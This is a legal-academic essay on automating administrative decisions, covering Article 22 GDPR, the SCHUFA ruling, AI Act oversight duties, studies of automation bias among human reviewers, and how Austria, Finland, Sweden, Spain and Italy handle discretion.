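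Thorough reasons do not indicate a sound result either. In Raina and colleagues' experiment, the thoroughness of an analysis had practically no relation to whether GPT-5.4 predicted the court's decision correctly. The experiment also raises doubts about using language models as graders. The three models agreed with one another more than the law students did, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average. Benchmarks that rely on such graders may partly measure whatever qualities language models tend to rate highly. Nagl and colleagues found a closer match with human marks, with a correlation of 0.76. They treat a grade as one of several that competent examiners might give.

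The rate of reversal on appeal has the advantage of resting on the judgments of real courts, but it can't be measured for simulated decisions, which no court reviews. For real decisions, it leaves out people who never appeal. It is also a poor measure of how well discretion is used, because German courts review discretion only in part. A program that always chose the harshest lawful measure and gave tidy reasons might rarely be reversed.

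Another test is to change one fact and check whether the result moves in the right direction. If a child's illness becomes more serious, a model should never become more likely to favour expelling her father, whatever it decided before. Changing his surname should make no difference. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to hard legal questions, keeping the law and facts the same while varying the advocates' skill. A decision-maker should be open to good arguments, but not so easily swayed that whether a father can stay depends on his lawyer's skill.

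Such tests suit discretionary decisions better than checking each decision against a correct answer, because they only require people to agree on which facts matter and in which direction. Researchers could run them on officials as well as machines. They cannot show how ill the child must be before her father may stay, because whoever decided the correct answer would first have to weigh the interests.

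## Human review in place of a human decision

Lawmakers who want faster procedures cannot wait until somebody has settled questions such as how ill a child must be before her father may stay. Many have compromised by letting a machine decide a case or recommend a result, provided a person can intervene. Human review means that an official reconsiders the case after the machine has produced its decision or recommendation. EU law relies on it in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, which apply in Germany alongside § 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act.

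### Article 22 step by step

The EU has had a rule on automated decisions since 1995, and Article 22 GDPR follows it closely. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, traces the rule to the fear that full automation harms human dignity and lets human decision-makers abdicate responsibility. Anyone who applies the article to an official decision has to answer several questions in turn:

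1. Is there a decision about an individual? An order to demolish someone's house is one. A drone fee for a company is not, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.
2. Does the decision have legal effects, or affect the person to a similar degree? An administrative act has legal effects by definition.
3. Does it rest solely on automated processing, including profiling? If it does, Article 22 in principle forbids it.
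4. Does an exception apply? The decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.
5. Are there adequate safeguards? Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must itself lay down suitable safeguards.
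6. Does the decision rely on sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin? It may do so only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

The article is worded as a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, but European data protection authorities read it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

A German authority can normally use only the exception for national law, because it acts under statutes rather than contracts, and a person can hardly give free consent to the office that will decide whether they may stay in the country. Read literally, this exception does not guarantee human intervention. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely closed that gap in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, where it counted human intervention among the safeguards that a national law must provide.

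The rule on sensitive data would make expulsions difficult to automate. The doctor's letter about the daughter's illness contains health data, so a statute that let a program use the letter would have to serve a substantial public interest. A program that ignored the letter would avoid this problem but weigh the interests wrongly.

None of the six questions is about whether the decision involves weighing. Article 22 treats a broadcasting contribution notice and an expulsion alike, and parliament can authorise automating either if the safeguards are adequate. Article 22 therefore supports a right to human review much better than it supports the claim that a just weighing needs a human from the start.

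### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman a loan because of her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. The company explained its method in outline but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

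The Court of Justice disagreed in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about the contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If the lender alone had been treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how the score was calculated.

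Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call the aim of this ruling commendable but report a commentator's objection that people may find it more difficult to prove that Article 22 protects them. The commentator reasons that how strongly a human relied on a score is harder to establish than whether a human took part in the decision, which is a fairly objective question.

It is also uncertain how far the ruling extends to public authorities. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas a building authority that uses its own program is responsible for both the recommendation and the order. A court could limit the ruling because there is no comparable gap in responsibility. The wider reading is more convincing, because otherwise an authority could avoid Article 22 by having someone sign the program's output.

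Some influential systems would probably fall outside even the wider reading. Palmiotto recounts that between 2015 and 2020 the British Home Office used a program that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials examined applicants in the higher levels more closely. When two organisations challenged the program, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office stopped using the program in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. An official told that an applicant is risky may well find more reasons to refuse, but it would be hard to show that she drew strongly on the risk level.

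### An explanation the person can use

The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) of February 2025, concerns what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Article 15 GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

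The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

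An explanation of this kind suits a program with fixed thresholds. The widow in the unlawful house could learn that it would have been spared if the authority had known about it for ten years instead of seven. With a language model, an authority could run the father's file again without the doctor's letter and tell him whether the recommendation changed. He would still not know why his daughter's illness should count for less than the danger to the public. He needs that reason if he wants to argue that the authority weighed the interests wrongly, and § 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act generally entitles him to it, whoever or whatever prepared the decision.

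### What the omnibus proposals have changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The amendments to the GDPR have since proceeded separately from those to the AI Act.

The Commission wanted to reword Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a rule allowing such decisions under certain conditions. Companies could also have relied on the exception for contracts even when a human was able to make the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could become the default in fields such as employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The EU's data protection authorities asked for clarification, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

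The member states have been more cautious. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. The draft of 21 May, published as the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to such decisions. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* does not list automated decisions among the main changes. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany's objections concerned matters such as cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the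 final negotiations begin. Until they succeed, Article 22 applies in its original wording.

The dispute matters more to banks than to German authorities, because the Commission's text and the May draft both keep the exception for national law. Under either, a German parliament could still authorise automated decisions if it provided suitable safeguards.

The AI Act has been amended, and the amendments are already in force. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, an authority that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

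Authorities do not have to comply with these duties yet. The amending act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of the systems that authorities use, citing late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. It also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about it, and need only take measures to help them learn.

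Even in 2028, the oversight duties will depend on the field in which a system is used, not on whether officials weigh interests. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help officials decide on public benefits and on asylum and residence applications, or assess the risk posed by people who have entered the country. The duties would probably cover a program that predicts whether the father will commit another robbery, but probably not one that recommends demolishing the widow's house, because the list does not mention building control.

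### A signature without a decision

A program that is not allowed to issue a demolition order can still recommend one and draft the entire letter. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that civil servants may then stop exercising their discretion and accept the recommendation uncritically.

Suppose an official receives 40 such drafts on Monday morning and signs them all by lunch. § 35a does not prohibit this, since a human has acted in every case. But nobody has considered whether partial removal would be enough or whether an owner's situation is unusual, so a court can annul the orders for failure to exercise discretion.

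The owners would first have to convince the court that this happened. When officials wrote the grounds themselves, a missing fact or a paragraph copied from another case often showed that they had been careless. A language model can produce two pages on partial removal, the neighbouring houses and the owner's age, whether or not anybody has thought about them. A court reading a good draft may therefore not notice that no official used any discretion. An owner's lawyer could ask how long the official had the file open, but the authority may not have recorded it.

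The doctrine of unused discretion does not help the father, because expulsion is a bound decision. If the judges confirm the machine's result that the public interest prevails, the order stands even though nobody at the immigration office weighed the interests.

EU law may sometimes be stricter here. An official who signs whatever the program produces draws strongly on it, so her decisions could count as automated under the SCHUFA ruling and require a statute that authorises them. The same demolition order would then be partly automated under German procedural law and fully automated under the GDPR. The legal position would depend on how much officials actually rely on the program's output.

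### Whether reviewers really decide

The best-known figure on how often staff overrule a program comes from Polish job centres. In 2014 Poland introduced a program that used the answers to 24 questions to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The profile was meant to be advice, and staff could change it. According to Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, staff changed it in 0.58 per cent of cases. They had little time, feared trouble with their superiors and tended to consider the program objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal had objected to the legal basis.

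Such a low figure strongly suggests that most staff simply accepted the profile, but does not prove it. Staff corrected at most about one error in nine if the program was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, but they may have corrected nearly all of its errors if it was wrong in 0.6 per cent. Staff also entered the answers themselves, so some may have chosen answers to get the profile they thought right and had no need to change it.

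Experiments can separate these explanations because the researchers control the advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the third group being civil servants. Participants had to decide whether to renew teachers' contracts and received a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other information. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had.

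Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments. This is limited reassurance, because people can also defer too much to experts. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction if it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. A reviewer who did this would correct the algorithm's mistakes for some people but not for others.

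The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that a recent scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for scrutiny, and thousands of families fell into debt after being wrongly accused. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. As Palmiotto points out, that system did not take the final decisions either. The experiment therefore tested officials when they were unusually attentive, and they had no backlog of files to get through.

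Human reviewers can do better when they have information the machine lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova 2020) studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had their own grounds for doubt because they had spoken to the callers and could see other records. An official who receives only the machine's summary of a file has no such grounds for doubting it.

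Newer studies are less encouraging. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system. Officials have different loyalties, but they may be just as unsure when to override an AI.

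Training may not stop reviewers from accepting a machine's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to assess its answers critically. Half could consult correct advice from a language model on six cases, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73. The experiment was small, and without an untrained group it cannot show how much the training helped. An official who reviews a weighing of interests often has no equivalent of a correct diagnosis to check the draft against, which probably makes a plausible draft even harder to reject.

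*Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), an experiment with 2,784 participants, found that the design of the task matters too. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Paying them for accuracy made no consistent difference, while those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Many authorities would ask an official to give reasons only when she departs from the recommendation, which makes it easier to agree. It would be better to require a short explanation in her own words whether or not she agrees.

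In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they generally assumed people could oversee algorithms, although research suggested they could not. He argues that the promise of oversight also makes a faulty system easier to introduce and gives the authority an employee to blame when it fails. Green wants authorities to justify using the algorithm and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to examine and approve the plan before the system is introduced.

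His demand for evidence is reasonable, but the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too sweeping. The hotline staff in Pennsylvania did so to some extent, with their own information and some freedom to disagree with the algorithm. Staff at the Polish job centres had little time and had reason to fear disagreeing with it. An authority can change these conditions more easily than it can change its officials' psychology.

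### Approval, review on request and sampling

An authority can arrange human review in three main ways: an official approves each decision before it takes effect, reconsiders a decision only if the person affected asks, or checks a sample of decisions. The arguments for a human decision-maker support these arrangements to different degrees.

| Argument for a human | Approval beforehand | Review on request | Sampling |
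|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody can notice reasons that nobody listed | Yes, if the official reads the file | Only for people who ask | Only in the sampled cases |
| The person can address a human | Only if there is a hearing | Yes | No |
| An appointed official makes the choice that parliament left open | Yes, if she really decides | Only after a request | No, officials only supervise the program |
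| Somebody can answer for the result in this case | Yes, if she holds the view she signs | Only after a request | No, only for the system as a whole |

*Approval beforehand* is the only arrangement compatible with § 35a when the authority has discretion. In theory it satisfies almost every argument, but most of the entries in its column depend on what the official actually does when she approves a decision.

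Time per case is the easiest thing to measure. An official who needs two minutes per page takes two hours to read a 60-page file. If her recorded time for such files is typically six minutes, she is approving summaries. Six minutes may be plenty for a garden shed application, so the authority should compare times for cases of similar difficulty.

The share of recommendations that officials change shows how well they review only if the authority knows how many needed changing. It can find out by mixing in drafts with deliberate faults, such as one that omits a doctor's letter, and withdrawing them before they go out. Officials who catch 45 of 50 faulty drafts are really reviewing them, but those who catch only five are not, even if they edit many other drafts for style.

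Written reasons are better evidence if the official records a provisional view before she sees the recommendation. She can still change her mind, but a court can then see what she first thought and what persuaded her. This takes time, and an authority that introduced the program to save staff will be tempted to skip it. Much of the saving from approving a recommendation comes from not reading the file, but the argument from judgement depends on the official reading it. A program that drafts the letter after the official has decided would save less but leave the weighing to her.

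Under *review on request*, a machine decides first, and a human then hears anyone affected who asks. This approach suits large numbers of simple decisions, and Austria's new law relies on it.

The arrangement also favours people who know how to complain. Huq warns that confident applicants can talk an official into the wrong result, while the blind widow who cannot read the letter may not ask for review at all. The authority should therefore record who asks for review as well as how often it succeeds. If 10 per cent of owners with a lawyer ask but only 1 per cent of those without one do, the remedy favours people with lawyers.

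The reviewer must also be free to weigh the interests again. Under the traditional German objection procedure, the authority examines whether a decision was expedient as well as lawful, so it can choose a different lawful measure. A reviewer who checks only whether the program ran correctly cannot accept the daughter's offer to remove the house later. Signs of real review would include new facts in the file, a conversation with the person affected, and reasons that respond to what she said. If almost no objections succeeded, that would be suspicious unless an independent check had shown that the original decisions were sound.

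*Sampling* is closest to Green's idea of overseeing the system instead of relying on a person in each case. It can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single file, such as harsher treatment of owners with foreign surnames. But no official has weighed the interests in the cases outside the sample.

The larger the sample, the more likely reviewers are to find rare errors. If a program goes wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors. With 300 cases, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. An authority that finds no errors in 100 files therefore has little evidence that the program is sound.

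Where several results are lawful, two officials should decide each sampled case separately, without seeing the program's answer. If the officials agree with each other in 80 per cent of cases and with the program in 78 per cent, the program disagrees with them barely more often than they disagree with each other. If they agree with the program in only 50 per cent, someone needs to find out why. Written reasons also help, because the program may reach the same result as the officials while overlooking an interest they considered important.

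Reviewing a sample of decisions is useful only if the authority corrects any fault it finds in the program and looks for earlier decisions with the same fault. § 48 of the Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority withdraw an unlawful act even after it has become final. An authority can correct a fee notice this way years later, but an owner whose house has already been demolished can at best claim compensation.

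## Where other legal systems draw the line

When a German authority has discretion, § 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an official to adopt the decision before it takes effect. Other EU countries are subject to the same European rules on automated decisions, but most do not prohibit automating a decision solely because it involves discretion.

Austria is the most instructive comparison. Its administrative law shares much of its vocabulary with Germany's. Austria used to require a human for every written decision, but its parliament voted in autumn 2026 to drop that requirement.

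### An approval that the constitution did not require

Under § 18(3) of Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act (*Allgemeines Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, AVG), an official must approve every written decision, and lawyers take "official" to mean a human being. The rule applies even to notices that a computer produces in large numbers. Without approval, a decision does not come into existence. According to the explanatory notes to the 2026 bill, in Österreichisches Parlament's *Regierungsvorlage*, approval requires an act of will in each case.

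The rule applies whether or not a decision involves weighing interests, so a fixed fee needs a human just as much as a demolition order does. Special statutes made a few exceptions, including one for the contribution to ORF, Austria's public broadcaster.

According to the notes, Austria's Constitutional Court held in 1987 (VfSlg. 11.590) that the constitution does not require a decision to have a signature or a recognisable official behind it. The decision also need not be traceable to the mental process by which a particular person formed an intention. Austrian constitutional law therefore does not require a human will behind an administrative act, which is an old point of dispute in Germany.

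To ensure legal protection, the court required the authority to have a "determining influence" on the automated process. A person can challenge a decision effectively only if it is clear which authority is responsible for it and if that authority really caused it. The court would not have accepted a computing centre that issued decisions in an authority's name without the authority's involvement. In 2006 the Administrative Court added that a contractor may enter the data and run the program on the authority's behalf.

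This reasoning is about attribution. It ensures that the widow with the unlawful house knows whom to sue, but not that anyone has considered her blindness. The 1987 decision is also a weak basis for letting a language model exercise discretion, because one of the provisions before the court concerned penalty orders, a shortened procedure for minor offences.

### What § 18a allows

The bill adds a new § 18a to the AVG. Under the text in Österreichisches Parlament's *Regierungsvorlage*, an authority that wants to issue decisions without a human has to go through several steps:

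1. *An ordinance.* The highest authority in the field names the matters that programs may decide. Where it has not done so, the authority itself may issue the ordinance. A special statute can rule this out or permit the automation directly.
2. *Suitability.* The facts, the legal questions and the state of the art must make the matter suitable. If the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health data, EU law must also allow their use.
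3. *Determining influence.* The system must be sufficiently traceable, and a competent authority must have tested it and documented the tests before its use. The authority must also be able to intervene and must carry out continuous checks.
4. *Publication.* The authority announces on its website which matters it automates. Only proceedings that begin after the announcement qualify.
5. *Labelling.* Each decision carries an official electronic signature and a notice that no human was involved.

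A German authority has to wait for a lawmaker, whereas its Austrian counterpart may be able to issue the necessary ordinance itself.

Discretion becomes relevant at the second step. According to the notes, an authority can settle in advance how it will exercise its discretion, and the same applies to how it interprets indeterminate legal concepts. The boundary between the two, which causes so much trouble under § 35a, therefore hardly matters. Suitability for automation depends instead on complexity, and a matter is less suitable the more difficult its facts and law are. The best candidates are mass procedures in which the law determines nearly everything and an official would mostly compare documents or entries on a form.

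This test produces more sensible results in some of the German examples. A drone fee that can range from €20 to €50 but always comes to €50 would be easy to automate without first amending the fee schedule. An expulsion would probably fail the test, whether or not the law classifies it as a bound decision, because the outcome depends on the details of a family's life.

But the test sets no fixed limit on automation, so more decisions become suitable as systems improve. The authorities that judge suitability also hope to save time by automating. This flexibility is acceptable to those who object only that machines weigh interests badly, but not to those who want an official to be accountable for the decision.

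The traceability requirement has a similar weakness. The notes are cautious about learning systems, but conclude that such systems must be able to meet the requirement because authorities could otherwise hardly ever use them. On their reading, the authority needs only enough information to make a well-founded forecast of the results. This interpretation of a safeguard is circular. Forecasting that a system will treat 98 per cent of unlawful houses as the authority would wish is also different from making a decision about the widow's house.

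In Austria, no decision comes into being if the ordinance or the electronic signature is missing, whereas under German law a decision automated without permission normally remains valid until somebody challenges it. If the authority has merely neglected its tests or checks, the Austrian decision is unlawful but can become final.

The notes also define a decision as fully automated if a program generates its content and no official checks and confirms it before it goes out. A draft counts as an official's decision only if she has examined it comprehensively. An official who signs 40 drafts without reading them would therefore arguably be issuing fully automated decisions, which would not exist in law unless an ordinance covered them. Proving that she had not read them would still be difficult.

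### An objection that removes the decision

The most unusual part of the bill is the remedy in § 57b, which lets anyone who receives an automated decision object within two weeks without giving reasons. The decision then loses its effect, even if it was correct, and only a human can approve a new one. Anyone dissatisfied with the new decision can challenge it in court.

This remedy is stronger than most rights to human review because the authority cannot reject the objection. The widow's daughter would only need to write that her mother objects, and the official who took over could consider the family's offer to remove the house later. This also weakens the complaint that the program could not have produced that solution.

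The remedy still depends on somebody reading the letter and acting within two weeks. The explanatory notes describe an annex that would summarise each automated decision in simple language, but the June bill itself does not require one. If the widow missed the deadline, the authority could still change the order in her favour at any time, but only if it noticed her situation.

Under § 68(2a), by contrast, the authority or its superior can annul or alter an automated decision within two months of issuing it, even to the person's disadvantage, without having to establish that the decision was unlawful. The notes compare this power to an emergency brake for errors that may have affected a large number of cases. It could harm a grant recipient who has already spent the money, although the authority must spare acquired rights as far as possible.

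Court decisions remain with humans. The notes to the March draft, also published by Österreichisches Parlament, give as reasons the separation of powers and doubt about whether the criteria from the 1987 ruling apply to courts. Anyone who objects and then sues can therefore have two humans consider the case. For discretionary decisions, however, the judge does not simply choose again, because Austrian administrative courts also respect discretion that an authority has used lawfully.

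### From the March draft to the June bill

The Austrian government published a draft for consultation in March 2026 and sent a revised bill to parliament in June. The original draft, Österreichisches Parlament's *Entwurf*, gave people a right to opt out of automation in advance, but the revised bill removed it.

| | March draft | June bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may select matters for automation | The highest authority in the field | The highest authority or, where it has not acted, the authority itself |
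| Opting out in advance | Yes, in the application or within a week of learning of the proceedings | No |
| Objecting afterwards | Within two weeks | Within two weeks |
| Interrupting the program | At any time, with an official continuing the case | The authority must be able to intervene |
| Correction by the authority | Two variants: within six months if the decision was unlawful, or within three months without that condition | Within two months, without that condition |

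Anyone can still have an official make the final decision by objecting, which limits the effect of losing the opt-out. But a person who wanted a human from the beginning must now wait for a machine's decision and then have it set aside. She also cannot avoid automated steps along the way, such as an order to complete an application, and a program may continue to issue these even after a successful objection.

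The change in who issues the ordinance is more important for the weighing of interests. A ministry that selects matters for the whole country is less directly affected by the backlog in a particular office. According to the notes, a central ordinance will usually be preferable for uniformity, but the bill does not require one.

### Critics and the vote

The bar association, ÖRAK, criticised the March draft for attributing automated decisions only to "the authority". It argued that a human must bear final responsibility even if no human has to approve the decision. Under the 1987 ruling, attribution to an authority is enough, so the association was asking for more than the constitution requires. But its demand fits the argument that some person must be able to stand by the result.

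The digital rights organisation epicenter.works (2026) likewise wants humans to keep final responsibility for state decisions. Its open letter, *Offener Brief AVG*, accepts fully automated decisions in clearly defined, low-risk, rule-based mass procedures, but objects that § 18a takes too little account of how differently language models work. An annex, *Beilage Offener Brief*, adds that biased results are inherent in the technology, so an authority cannot avoid them by choosing another supplier. The organisation's statement on the March draft, *AVG KI in der Verwaltung*, also pointed out that Austria had no independent body to supervise the administration's use of AI.

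Klagsverband (2026), an association that supports victims of discrimination, wanted the draft to state whether authorities could use systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. It found the notes' general reference to the Act inadequate.

Supporters mostly defended the law as if it were narrower than it is. The Economic Chamber, WKÖ (2026), spoke of simple and standardised mass procedures. According to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), the state secretary for digitalisation gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. Wolfgang Gerstl of the conservative ÖVP assured parliament that no decision would simply be left to an AI. That may be the government's intention, but § 18a permits leaving decisions to an AI where an ordinance allows it and the safeguards are in place.

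In parliament, Markus Tschank of the right-wing FPÖ called the bill too vague and constitutionally doubtful, and his party stressed that AI must not displace human responsibility and judgement (FPÖ 2026). Süleyman Zorba of the Greens complained that the authorities, not parliament, would determine where automation is used. Veit Dengler, an independent, supported automation but wanted the law to separate it from generative AI. His proposal has the advantage of matching the constitutional case law, which developed around programs whose results an authority can fix in advance.

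The constitutional committee approved the bill on 16 September 2026. The opposition asked for improvements but did not reject it in principle, as APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026) reports. A week later the National Council passed it with the votes of the ÖVP, the Social Democrats and the liberal NEOS, against those of the FPÖ and the Greens, according to Cornelißen. The Federal Council, which represents the states, approved it on 8 October; APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) again records the opposition's dissent. The bill takes effect at the end of the day on which the Federal Law Gazette publishes it. Even then, a program can decide a matter only if an ordinance or a special statute allows it.

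### Finland: case-by-case consideration

Finland's rule best fits the idea that a human must weigh the interests. Since May 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to decide a matter automatically only if it has judged beforehand that nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed whatever does.

The second situation allows a useful division of labour. For example, an official could assess how far an illness limits a claimant's daily life, and a program could then calculate the benefit and issue the decision. A human would do the difficult part, although no human would approve the final letter.

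The Finnish legislature wanted to protect good administration, legal certainty and officials' personal responsibility under the constitution. Programs must therefore follow rules that people have written in advance, which excludes systems that derive their own rules from data. The authority must also adopt a formal decision to introduce the system. A private individual must normally be able to request a correction free of charge, and a program may not decide on that request. This right to request a correction is not required if the automated decision gives the person what she asked for.

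Tax assessment was the most important use of automation before the reform and one of the reasons for it. In 2019 the deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the Tax Administration for automating assessments without an adequate legal basis. The new rules allow the Tax Administration to keep automating ordinary assessments but require an official for any that depend on a disputed judgement about the taxpayer's circumstances.

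Under the Finnish test, an expulsion like the German one would clearly require a human, even though German law treats it as a bound decision. The drone fee might not, because an authority could conclude that choosing €50 every time involves no individual consideration. The test therefore avoids both mismatches of § 35a. Its weakness is that the authority must recognise in advance which matters need individual attention.

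### Sweden: a permission without a limit

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows one official to make a decision alone, several to make it together, or an authority to make it automatically. It does not mention discretion or the type of decision. The government said the provision was meant to make clear that authorities do not need a special statute to automate decisions.

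Swedish lawmakers thus treat automation as one of several ways to reach a decision. The ordinary duties to be objective, to investigate and to give reasons apply in any case. Using a program that ignored a relevant interest would breach these duties, as it would in Bavaria. Municipalities had to wait longer because, until an amendment took effect in July 2022, their law allowed elected boards to delegate decisions only to people.

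The permit Swedes need before learning to drive shows how this works with an open legal term. Applicants must be suitable in view of their personal and medical circumstances. A program can approve someone with no recorded offences or illnesses and pass the others to an official, who considers how serious and how recent a drink-driving conviction is. This arrangement is sensible, but it comes from how the Transport Agency organises its work, not from § 28. The section would not prevent a less careful authority from letting the program refuse everyone with a conviction.

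Section 28 is also so brief that it may not comply with EU law. It contains none of the safeguards that Article 22 GDPR requires, so an authority has to rely on the general rules for correcting and appealing decisions.

### Spain and Catalonia: responsible bodies and objective criteria

Article 41 of Spain's Act 40/2015 defines an automated administrative action as one in which no public employee has directly intervened. It requires the administration to name in advance the body that sets the specifications and is responsible for programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control. The administration must also name the body that answers for the result if somebody appeals. At the national level, a 2021 decree also requires the head of the competent body to authorise the automation in a published resolution.

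These rules are meant to ensure that somebody is responsible for the system. They do not exclude discretion. Under a separate 2021 reform, the labour inspectorate can issue automated infringement notices based on its data, for instance when an employer's records are inconsistent. These notices can lead to a fine, so the absence of an inspector matters more than it does with a certificate.

Catalonia is stricter. Article 44 of its Act 26/2010 allows automation only for acts that a program can adopt using objective criteria and parameters. The reason is clear from the same article, which describes automated action as establishing that legal requirements are met and ordering the consequences the law provides. A program could award a grant based on household income and number of children, but it could not decide which of two theatre companies had the more promising artistic project.

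On a strict reading, the Catalan rule excludes discretionary decisions from automation, because no objective criterion determines the answer when an authority has a real choice. On a more generous reading, the authority can create the criterion itself. A grants office that gives 10 points for each performance in a small town uses its discretion when it sets the points, and a program can then add them up. The generous reading raises the same problem as putting a German demolition guideline into software, since a theatre company with an excellent reason for performing only in Barcelona would get no points for that reason.

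Spain's government took up part of Ponce Solé's call for a "reserve of humanity" in its 2021 Charter of Digital Rights, which would reserve discretionary decisions to people unless legislation provides for automated ones with adequate safeguards. The Charter is not binding, and the exception is wide enough to cover a law like Austria's. Still, the Charter places the burden of justification on those who want to automate.

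### Italy: from court rulings to the 2025 AI law

Italy's rules on automated administrative decisions grew out of disputes over teaching posts. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to posts across Italy. Some were sent to distant provinces even though lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted, and nobody could explain why. Their cases reached the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

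In ruling no. 2270 of April 2019, the court accepted the use of algorithms but treated the rule behind them as an administrative decision, which must be reasonable and open to inspection. The computer must not have any discretion. The administration must exercise its discretion when it designs the program, and must provide a defined solution for every possible case. In ruling no. 8472 of December 2019, the court went further and found no reason in principle to confine algorithms to bound decisions.

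The two rulings are compatible if an authority can weigh the interests in advance. The December ruling offers a partial remedy for cases that the designers did not foresee. It requires that people be able to learn that an algorithm was used and understand its logic, that the algorithm not discriminate, and that a human be able to check the automated decision and confirm or refute it. The 2023 code on public contracts adopted these principles.

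Italy's AI law, Law no. 132 of September 2025, changes the position for newer systems. Under Article 14, public administrations may use AI only to support their decisions. The human decision-maker keeps the power to decide and remains solely responsible for the result. The law seeks greater efficiency, among other aims, while respecting human autonomy. For example, a language model could summarise teachers' requests to move closer to a sick parent and suggest an order of priority, but an official at the education ministry would have to decide on them.

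What Article 14 allows depends on whether the system counts as AI, not on whether the decision is discretionary or bound. The law takes its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, which does not cover programs whose rules come entirely from people. Such a program could probably still make decisions under the principles of 2019. This is almost the reverse of § 35a, since a conventional points system may apply discretion that officials have settled in advance, while a language model may not decide even a simple bound case by itself.

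| System | Does discretion exclude full automation? | Authorisation required | Access to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, § 35a | Yes, as does a margin of appreciation | A legal provision for the field | An official decides from the start |
| Austria, § 18a of the 2026 bill | Not in itself; the matter must be suitable | An ordinance, possibly by the authority itself, or a special statute | Objection within two weeks, without reasons, leads to a new human decision |
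| Finland | Yes, if the case needs individual consideration that no official has given it | General statute, written processing rules and a formal decision to introduce the system | A human decides on a request for correction |
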